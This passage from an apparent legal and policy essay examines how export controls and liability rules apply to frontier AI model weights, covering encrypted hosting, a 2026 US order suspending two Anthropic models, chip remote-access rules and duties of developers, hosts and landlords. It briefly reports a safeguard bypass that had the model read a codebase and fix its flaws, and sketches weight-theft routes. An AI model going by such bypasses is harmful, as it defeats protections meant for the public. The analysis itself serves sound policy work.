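The sender and the recipient can be the same company, so a Californian developer can keep an encrypted backup in Ireland without exporting it. Someone in Ireland who can access the encrypted file hasn't received an export either. Custody of the file has moved, but this doesn't count as an export under the regulations as long as the developer keeps control.

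The exemption may not apply if the developer keeps its keys in the host's key management service and the host can use them to decrypt the weights.

Handing over a decryption key requires the same licence as handing over the weights if the person who transfers the key knows that doing so will lead to an unlicensed release. Suppose the developer stores an encrypted backup in Ireland in January, which requires no licence, and emails the key to an Irish engineer in March. Sending the key requires whatever licence the developer would have needed to send the engineer the weights.

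The bureau originally proposed to define the transfer of a key as an export in its own right. Companies objected that this might make their keys controlled items, even when they stored and moved the keys separately from the data. Under the final rule, the licence requirement depends on what the key will unlock.

The exemption is much more useful for storing a model than for running one, because chips need decrypted weights. If a host's staff in a foreign data centre can copy those decrypted weights, the developer will struggle to argue that it sent the host only an encrypted file.

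### When a host's foreign engineer reads the weights

The 2016 rule also undermines the conclusion that Nixon Peabody drew from the earlier letters. Under the rule, anyone whose act causes a release needs the same authorisation as an exporter, even if they release the technology only to themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of someone who hacks into a database or uses a password to take technology from it. That person, rather than whoever stored the technology, is responsible for the release.

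The French engineer in Oregon who copies the weights without permission would therefore be the one who needed a licence. The engineer could be liable without knowing that the file was controlled, even after copying the wrong folder by mistake. The developer would be liable only if it conspired with the engineer, or stored the weights there knowing that the engineer would break the rules.

The answer changes if somebody gives the engineer access on purpose. The table covers the case where a licence is required to release these weights to a French citizen.

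| What happens in the host's US data centre | Is there a release? | Who probably needs the licence |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer could read the weights but never does | No | Nobody |
| The engineer copies a well-encrypted file and has no key | No | Nobody |
| The engineer copies the readable weights without permission | Yes | The engineer |
| The host gives the engineer the key, knowing what it opens | Yes | The host, and the engineer who uses the key |
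| The developer sends the engineer the weights to fix a fault | Yes | The developer |

The fourth case is hard to reconcile with the 2011 advisory opinion, which excused a host whose foreign administrators monitor customers' data. The regulation is newer and outranks an advisory opinion. But the bureau kept the opinion on its list, and a host that relied on it would have a reasonable defence, at least for routine monitoring.

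None of this gives the developer or the host a duty to guard the weights well. The bureau described the company whose database is hacked as an "unwitting victim". A developer that leaves its weights on a badly protected server and loses them to a Chinese hacker may have been negligent, but it probably hasn't exported anything. These regulations would penalise careless storage only if the theft was so likely that the developer could be said to know it was coming. A public admission that no company could stop a determined state probably isn't enough to show such knowledge, because it concerns whether an attack would succeed, not whether one is about to happen.

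### A control on weights that never took hold

The table is based on the assumption that a licence is required, which has rarely been true. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the items that need licences on the Commerce Control List and gives each an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Weights had no ECCN of their own until January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration created ECCN 4E091 through the bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule*.

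The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were exempt. California later used almost the same threshold in its safety law. The letter E in the entry's number classifies it as technology rather than software, which put weights within the deemed export rule.

The control also applied to weights that had never been in the United States, if the model was trained in a data centre that used certain advanced chips subject to US controls. It covered fine-tuned and quantised versions too, so compressing the file did not avoid it. A French developer that trained a large enough model in France on such chips might have needed US permission to send its own weights to India.

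The rule came closer than most American law to giving hosts a security duty. It let approved data centre operators receive advanced chips under a general authorisation. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that baseline security obligations for those operators were due to start in January 2026.

Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation" and announced that it was rescinding it, including the control on weights. It also said it wouldn't enforce the rule in the meantime.

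Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded in May 2025, but the provision on foreign-trained weights was still in the published regulations in April 2026. The bureau formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Closed weights remain subject to the regulations after the removal. Like other unlisted items, they can still need a licence if they are going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted company or a forbidden use such as weapons development. Releasing them to an ordinary French engineer in Oregon, however, now usually needs no licence, whoever caused the release. The government can still require one from a particular company by sending it a letter. The regulations don't cover published weights, because they exclude technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on.

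### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent it. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. For example, a British researcher in San Francisco could no longer use a model they might have helped train, although an American colleague could.

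Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality as prompts came in, according to The Next Web (2026). The shutdown included Americans, whom the order didn't mention. The order didn't tell Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

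Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

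Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that one narrow weakness was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that no developer could release a new model under that standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and its account of the evidence is one-sided because the government didn't publish its own.

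Commerce lifted the directive on 30 June, 18 days after sending it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the models came back with new guardrails.

### Whether answering a prompt releases a model

The government used a power to tell a particular company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for something that would otherwise not require one. This power lets the government act within hours, without first adding an item to the Control List. The public saw the terms only because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's essay, written before the order was lifted, is the most detailed analysis of the terms.

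The letter cited a section of the regulations on military-intelligence uses in a limited group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals of every country, and the letter didn't say what military-intelligence use the two models served. The letter also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits a powerful new model much better, but it also concerns exports, so the government would have to show that access to a model is an export.

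The Harvard Law Review expected the government to argue that letting someone use a frontier model amounts to releasing it, because of distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The government could argue that if a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through the ordinary website, it makes little difference that the weights stayed in Virginia.

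The main objection is that a user only sends a prompt and gets an answer, like the foreign customer in the 2014 opinion, and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The bureau stated in 2016 that potential access isn't a release, and a distant possibility of copying the model's abilities looks like potential access at most. Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with object code. Skilled people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, but the regulations don't treat showing someone object code in the United States as a deemed export.

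Distillation also doesn't explain why the order covered everyone. It takes a very large number of questions, so preventing it could justify a limit on bulk use, but hardly a ban on an Anthropic employee or a French lawyer who asks ten questions a day.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whose view the essay discusses, has suggested that the government might do better to focus on a model's answers. If a model explains how to make a controlled missile part, the explanation may be controlled technology, and the user has received it. The bureau's 2014 remark about a possible "export of technology" supports this. But the theory would restrict particular answers, while the letter restricted two whole models without naming any controlled item they might help someone build.

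According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic also had a plausible defence in the exemption for published software. This defence seems weaker, because the exemption covers software that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, and Anthropic's customers could neither download the weights nor share them.

The government's position was much stronger for the small group of Anthropic employees who handle the weights. Giving a foreign engineer a readable copy is probably a release of technology, and an order limited to those engineers would have raised few of these objections. It is less clear how the order applied to a host's foreign staff. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, and the 2011 opinion excused hosts, but the letter covered any "release of the model" to a foreign national. If Anthropic had deliberately given the readable weights to a host's foreign engineer, the order would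 have covered it.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency economic controls. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to ask for an injunction.

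Commerce lifted the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. Federal courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to order, unless the government seems likely to do the same thing again. No court appears to have decided whether using a model is an export, so the bureau could send another developer a similar letter, and that developer would have the same few hours to decide whether to obey.

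### Licences for chips that someone else rents

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a different approach to remote use in November 2026. American controls had kept advanced AI chips out of China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country, because renting computing power was a service. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions.

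The rule, section 744.24 of the regulations, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for supplying the chips, not for renting out their computing power. As Morrison Foerster explains, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is in one of those places.

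"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A frontier developer trains its models on far more than 760 H100s, so the threshold would cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model. It could also cover a company that only runs a popular model for customers. An operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

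The rule also binds people who acquire the chips later. Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 H100s for weather forecasting and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a developer from Beijing. The rented chips have a combined score of about 15.8 million. The regulations define a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the Japanese company now needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had never dealt with an American exporter.

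Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau also made claims about whether some earlier rentals had been legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from another law firm, concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's older position but doesn't entirely overturn it. Under the 2009 letter, hosts didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. A host with enough advanced chips now has good reason to find out where each large customer is headquartered and who owns it. Licences under an earlier rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, similarly depend on the recipient screening its customers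 for unauthorised remote users.

These rules require a host to know its customers, but not to protect their weights. They may still affect where weights are kept. A Chinese developer that can't rent chips in Japan may keep its models at home, out of reach of foreign hosts. A host may ask an American developer more questions before giving it space.

Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 statute to let the Commerce Department control foreign persons' remote access to items under US jurisdiction, as well as exports of them. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026. It appears to have gone no further in the Senate, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts.

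The Act's supporters were mainly thinking of rented chips. But weights are arguably an item too. If the Act covered them, the government could restrict remote use under a power Congress had granted for that purpose, and would no longer have to argue that answering a prompt releases a model.

### China's draft keeps use and deployment apart

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft that would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but it would not cover foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

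A Chinese developer that keeps a restricted model on servers in Shanghai could therefore sell answers to customers in Brazil without an export licence. It would need a licence to put the weights on a server in São Paulo to give those customers faster answers. The customers have only model access in the first case, while in the second a foreign host has custody of the weights and may be able to copy them.

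The 2009 and 2014 American opinions drew nearly the same line as the Chinese rule, but the June order did not follow it. The Chinese approach is easier to apply because a developer knows where it has put its weights but often doesn't know the nationality of the person typing a prompt. However, the Chinese rule doesn't address distillation or foreign users who ask a model for help with a weapon. The ministry said that preventing misuse was one of its aims, but the rule exempts websites and apps, so it can do little about misuse through them.

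The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and give new open-source exports a simpler licence. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the draft is final.

American and Chinese rules can apply to the same server. If the Beijing developer in the Japanese example loads a restricted model onto its 1,000 rented chips, the Japanese host needs an American licence for the use of the chips, and under the draft the developer would need a Chinese licence to deploy the weights. A host with an American licence could still have to wait for Chinese approval before the weights can leave China.

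## Arguments over who should owe the duties

Export rules can stop a host from renting chips to a prohibited customer, but they don't require the host to physically secure its servers. In Europe, the AI Act requires the developer to protect its model and NIS2 requires the host to protect its systems, but neither law determines which of them should have stopped a particular theft. A legislature starting afresh could put the duty on the owner alone, on every custodian or on whoever controls the weights. It could also layer the duties, so that the owner stays answerable to the public and must pass fixed security terms down to each company in the chain.

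### When one precaution isn't enough

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, later the judge in *Zuchowicz*, argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Lawyers often call this party the *least-cost avoider*. Because it pays for the accidents, it will take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent and skip those that cost more.

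Some thefts of weights have an obvious least-cost avoider. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the American standards institute NIST, warn that if the operator doesn't properly clear an accelerator's memory when a job ends, the next customer may be able to read what is left there. The operator can fix this for all its customers at once. The developer can most cheaply fix a weak password used by one of its own engineers.

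Often the developer and the host must both act to keep the weights secure. Suppose thieves can reach a model either by bribing one of the host's technicians or by stealing a login from one of the developer's engineers. If neither company acts, the expected loss is $50 million a year, including harm to third parties. Closing only one route reduces that loss only a little, because most thieves switch to the other.

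| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Host escorts its technicians | $5 million | $42 million | $47 million |
| Developer tightens its logins | $6 million | $42 million | $48 million |
| Both | $11 million | $5 million | $16 million |

If the law makes the host pay for every theft, the host will escort its technicians, but the developer will have no reason to tighten its logins. If the developer pays for everything, the reverse happens. Splitting the loss equally may be worse still, because neither may act. Either one, acting alone, would spend $5 million to cut its half of the loss from $25 million to $21 million, so each would act only if it expected the other to act too.

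Negligence law can do better here if courts know what each company should have done. If the developer has tightened its logins, a host that skips the escorts could have to pay the whole $42 million, so it will spend the $5 million. The example is realistic. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that concluded neither data centres nor AI laboratories were secure enough to keep weights from state hackers.

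The companies could also bargain. A host that had to pay for every theft would gain by giving the developer $6 million to tighten its logins. Calabresi suggested that when the least-cost avoider is hard to identify, the law might choose the "best briber", the party that can most easily pay others to take care. For weights this is usually the developer, which chooses its hosts and knows which files are dangerous. But its bargains work only to the extent that it can check that hosts keep them. And as the Hand formula showed, two companies left to themselves will ignore the harm to strangers.

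### The owner alone

The developer earns the profits from its model, so it seems fair for it to pay for guarding the weights. It has tested what the model can do without safeguards, while a host may know only that it is storing a large file. The developer also decides how many copies exist and where they go, so making it responsible for every copy would give it a reason to make fewer.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) supports part of this argument. It favours regulating a frontier developer's activities as a whole, because some risks, such as insider sabotage, have little to do with the properties of any one model. It does not settle which security measures the law should require.

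Several American proposals also focus on the developer. The June draft in the House would make large developers hire a licensed "Independent Verification Organization" to check on them twice a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act keeps these organisations and puts them under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI to nuclear material and pathogens, and goes further by proposing to place federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, to test whether safeguards prevent theft.

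Making the owner solely responsible is a problem because the owner often can't do the work of securing the weights. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so people the developer has never met are constantly opening the machines. On a service like Bedrock, the developer can't even log in. A duty the developer can't carry out would compensate victims after a theft but wouldn't prevent it.

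Supporters can answer that the developer could pay for a better host or build its own data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models and says companies could build them today with proven technology. However, these facilities would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. A developer couldn't run its ordinary commercial service in one, and would still need other companies' data centres.

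Nuclear law puts nearly all liability for an accident on the plant's operator. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions of the 1960s, the operator must pay even if it took every precaution, and victims generally can't sue anyone else, including the supplier of a faulty part. In return, countries may cap what the operator owes. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial cover. The drafters wanted victims to know whom to sue. They also wanted to spare insurers from covering the same accident under dozens of policies, and to protect suppliers from being ruined by claims over a single component.

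Parts of the nuclear liability scheme suit model weights. The original Vienna Convention lets people harmed by stolen nuclear material sue for up to 20 years after the theft, and a stolen model can also stay dangerous for a long time. If liability always fell on the developer, victims wouldn't have to prove which of three cloud providers the stolen copy came from.

The operator of a nuclear plant runs the site and can secure it, but an AI developer often can't secure the data centre that holds its model's weights. If the law excused the host, the company that controls the site would have less reason to protect it. Nuclear law can excuse suppliers partly because governments license and inspect the plants, and nobody does this for the data centres that hold frontier models.

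### Every custodian

One argument is that anyone who stores model weights should have to protect them, whether or not they own them. The people who run the site where weights are stored have the best chance of noticing a theft, because they control the doors and cameras and decide who repairs the machines. A model is also just as dangerous when the company storing it doesn't own it.

Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, explain why the building matters. More than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres rent space to several companies at once, and landlords rarely reveal who the other tenants are. Short-term local contractors often do the repairs. Shah and Feldman suggest minimum standards for entry, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware at sensitive AI sites. They accept that American regulators couldn't impose these abroad, where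 most of the construction is happening, so they advise developers at least to find out who the other tenants are.

Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich make a similar proposal in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts. They want a security standard specifically for AI data centres that starts with current good practice and later becomes strict enough to stop attacks by states. They argue that a private company will probably spend too little on security because it doesn't bear all the harm from a breach, which may also hurt competitors and national security. A standard would also let a host prove its security to customers and insurers.

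*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies should have legal duties of their own. They would act as "securers" of AI systems, keep records, and help governments check what their customers do. The last two duties are much more controversial because they require a company to know something about what its customers are computing, which it doesn't need to know to secure its buildings.

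Governments may become custodians too. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency access to those models, including their weights, at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Anyone proposing a duty on every custodian would have to include the agency or justify exempting it.

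American rules on dangerous pathogens already bind whoever holds the pathogens. A laboratory that possesses anthrax or another organism on the government's list of "select agents" must generally register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, even if someone else owns the sample. The FBI screens the people who will have access. The laboratory must keep an inventory and report any theft immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. Congress began regulating transfers of these organisms in 1996 and extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

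These rules even cover repair technicians, who may work within reach of the organisms only if the government has approved them or an approved person escorts them the whole time. The duty to report also suits weights better than California's, which usually begins only after someone has been injured. The inventory is less useful, because a thief can take a tiny sample, grow a large supply from it, and leave the original in the freezer, just as a thief can copy weights and leave the file in place.

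The comparison with the pathogen rules is weakest for a host that can't see what it stores, because a registered laboratory knows it has anthrax. The rules do cover a similar case, in which a diagnostic laboratory finds anthrax in a patient's sample. The laboratory isn't at fault for having accepted the sample, but once it identifies the organism it must report it, secure it and normally transfer or destroy it within seven days.

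A law on weights could likewise start the host's duty when the host learns that it holds them, and require the developer to tell it. More people would then know where the weights are and have a reason to attack that host, so the developer should tell only the staff who need to know. The alternative is to require hosts to inspect what they store. *Compute Monitoring*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, points out that hosts use encryption and promise confidentiality to protect their customers, but that governments could require them to get access to customers' data anyway. For weights that would be self-defeating, since the host's staff could then read a file that encryption had kept from them.

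### Whoever has control

Someone who can't read or run the weights can't leak a usable copy, so it may make sense to put the duty on those who can. Buytaert (2026), the founder of the website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each company should answer for the decisions it controls. Buytaert compares this to alcohol laws, which penalise both drunk drivers and the bars that serve them. The essay discusses open-weight models, not theft, but its reasoning easily applies to theft too. The developer would answer for its keys and logins, and the host for any administrator who could open the file.

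This allocation gives a host good reason not to hold the keys. It could store only encrypted files and use confidential computing, which Guo and Tomlinson say keeps out even the data centre's operator. Each host that did this would reduce the number of people able to steal the model. A small host could also limit its exposure without buying expensive insurance.

A host without decryption keys might neglect physical security if it owed no duty. Someone with the right equipment might still extract weights from a running accelerator, and the host may be the only company able to keep that person out. Supporters could reply that "control" should include the ability to get a readable copy by attacking the hardware. That would solve the problem, but for weights in use it would again impose a duty on nearly every company with access to the machines.

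US health privacy law does not use control as the test for who owes the duties. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds hospitals, insurers and their "business associates", the companies that handle patients' records for them. In 2016 the health department said that a cloud company storing encrypted records is a business associate even if it has no key. It reasoned that encryption doesn't stop records from being corrupted or becoming unavailable when a doctor needs them.

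That reason is weaker for weights, because a developer with other copies can replace a lost one. HIPAA also treats encryption as a strong protection against disclosure, so a company generally doesn't have to notify patients when a thief takes properly encrypted records without the key. A similar rule would be sensible for stored weights, but when weights are in use, a company's lack of a key is much weaker evidence that it couldn't have prevented the theft.

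### Layered duties

A chain of duties starts with the developer, which is usually the richest company involved and the easiest for a victim to find. The developer must impose certain terms on its host, and the host must impose them on its landlord. The law sets these terms, so a developer desperate for computing capacity can't bargain them away. Each company also owes its own duty for the security measures within its direct control.

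The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) works much like this. A "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on its behalf. The controller may use only processors that give sufficient guarantees, and their contract must include terms the regulation prescribes. A processor needs the controller's permission to bring in a subcontractor and must bind the subcontractor to the same obligations. If the subcontractor fails to meet them, the processor remains liable to the controller. Both controller and processor must keep the data secure, and a processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay.

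The people whose data is at stake never chose the processor and may not know it exists. The GDPR therefore lets them claim their full loss from any controller or processor responsible for part of it, and that company can then recover the others' shares. Someone harmed by a stolen model is in a similar position, because they cannot find out who owned the building that housed it. The comparison is less helpful before an attack, because a company can usually work out whose personal data has leaked, but nobody knows in advance whom a thief will harm with a model.

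HIPAA's history suggests that contracts alone weren't enough. At first, business associates had duties mainly through their contracts with hospitals and insurers. In 2009 Congress made them directly answerable to the government, and since 2013 the rules have also covered their subcontractors. A hospital still needs a proper contract with each business associate. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle a case that was partly about storing thousands of patients' records with a cloud company without a signed contract.

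However, HIPAA leaves a gap at the end of the chain. The health department doesn't count an ordinary cleaning company as a business associate, because its staff would see records only by accident. A landlord's maintenance contractor might be exempt for the same reason. The pathogen rules handle this better, because they let such workers in only with an escort.

The US government's rules for contractors that hold classified information are stricter. A company needs a facility clearance, its employees need personal clearances and a reason to see the material, and it must run a programme to detect insider threats. Before passing anything classified to a subcontractor, it must check that the subcontractor is cleared too. It must report a loss or suspected compromise even if no one has been harmed. The rules require vetting beforehand because nobody can take a secret back once an enemy has it,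 and the same is true of weights.

The government can insist on all this because it controls the secrets, writes the rules and is the customer. A developer has no such power over Amazon or Google, and commercial hosts use technicians in many countries where American clearances aren't available. Vetting also doesn't always work. Edward Snowden had a clearance and worked for a contractor when he copied a large number of the National Security Agency's files in 2013.

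The most serious criticism of layered duties is that each company may assume another is keeping the weights secure. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich list among the most urgent weaknesses to fix those for which several vendors share responsibility. Guo and Tomlinson's draft describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and data centre operators. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), Wiley interprets the draft as making security a shared responsibility, with more emphasis on operators. The draft leaves out the building, its staff and its power and cooling, which NIST plans to cover separately, so for now it contains little about a landlord's contractor.

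A law can reduce this risk by naming one company for each task and, as the GDPR does, letting victims claim full compensation from any company at fault. But someone still has to write down the tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that none of the widely used security standards it examined was designed for training AI models. For example, they don't adequately cover the snapshots that developers save during training. Developers and data centres must therefore treat their sites like ordinary ones or invent their own rules. The foundation recommends adapting an existing NIST standard instead of writing a new one. Wiley expects companies to write NIST's voluntary guidance into contracts, as they did with its earlier standards.

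Small hosts couldn't cover the losses from a serious theft. The FRONTIER Act has lighter rules for smaller developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Lighter rules for small hosts would be a mistake, because thieves would target those hosts. It would be better to base each host's duty on the model it holds and require insurance, though this could drive small hosts out of the market and leave developers more dependent on giant cloud companies that build rival models.

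The developer could also guarantee what its host owes. Large AI customers increasingly guarantee the obligations of the companies below them, according to *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter Measured AI, and a guarantee of damages for stolen weights would extend that practice. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could let companies buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they followed the rules. Belfield has developers mainly in mind, but this would also put pressure on hosts, which need the chips just as much.

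### The landlord's contractor

*Neoclouds* describes a chain of this kind in Texas. Ionic Digital leased its former bitcoin-mining site in Ward County to the host Nscale for ten and a half years. Nscale planned to install about 104,000 Nvidia chips there and supply computing power to Microsoft. If Microsoft ran another developer's model on those chips, Microsoft and Nscale would stand between that developer and the owner of the building.

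In a shorter, hypothetical chain, a developer keeps a model with a host that rents space from a landlord. The landlord doesn't check the background of the contractor it sends to repair a cooling unit. The host has left a cabinet unlocked and doesn't provide an escort. The cabinet holds a backup drive that the developer didn't encrypt, and the contractor copies it and sells the weights to criminals. They use the model to attack hospitals, causing $300 million of harm. The contractor has no money, the landlord can pay $20 million, the host can pay $40 million, and the developer can pay the full amount.

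| Duty falls on | Who pays the victims | Who reports the theft | Who had a legal reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | Developer: $300 million | Developer, once it finds out | Developer; the others only if their contracts say so |
| Every custodian | Host and landlord: $60 million at most | Host and landlord | Host and landlord |
| Whoever has control | Developer and host; perhaps the landlord | Developer and host | Developer and host |
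| Layered duties | Developer first, which then recovers up to $60 million | All three | All three |

A duty on custodians alone leaves the victims at least $240 million short, and it excuses the company that failed to encrypt the drive. Making the owner solely responsible compensates the victims fully but gives the landlord no reason of its own to vet contractors.

Basing the duty on control gives a strange result for the landlord. If the developer had encrypted the drive, the landlord would have had no control over the weights and no duty. Because the developer forgot, anyone the landlord let into the room could read the drive, so the landlord arguably acquired a duty unknowingly, through the developer's mistake. A court could avoid this result by asking who *decided* which people could read the weights, but that would excuse the landlord altogether.

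Under layered duties, the developer pays the victims and then claims from the other two. Even if a court found the developer only half to blame, the developer would bear $240 million rather than $150 million, because the others couldn't pay their shares in full. The developer, unlike the victims, chose the host and could have insisted on insurance, which justifies a result that may seem harsh.

Reports shouldn't have to pass through every company in the payment chain. If the landlord and the host each had 24 hours to tell the next company, and the developer then had 72 hours to tell the government, officials might not hear until five days after the landlord discovered the theft. In the Fireworks breach, Notion waited nine days to hear. Requiring the landlord to tell the government directly within 24 hours could cut the delay from five days to one. Even if the landlord didn't know whether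 anyone had copied a model, it could still report that a contractor had opened a tenant's cabinet.

The least-cost avoider here is probably the developer, since encrypting one drive would have cost very little and left the contractor with a useless file. If the contractor had instead used laboratory equipment to read the weights from a running accelerator, encrypting the backup would have made no difference, and the host or the landlord could have prevented the theft most cheaply by escorting the contractor. A legislature has to assign the duties before anyone knows which method a thief will use, which is a good reason to give each company its own duty.
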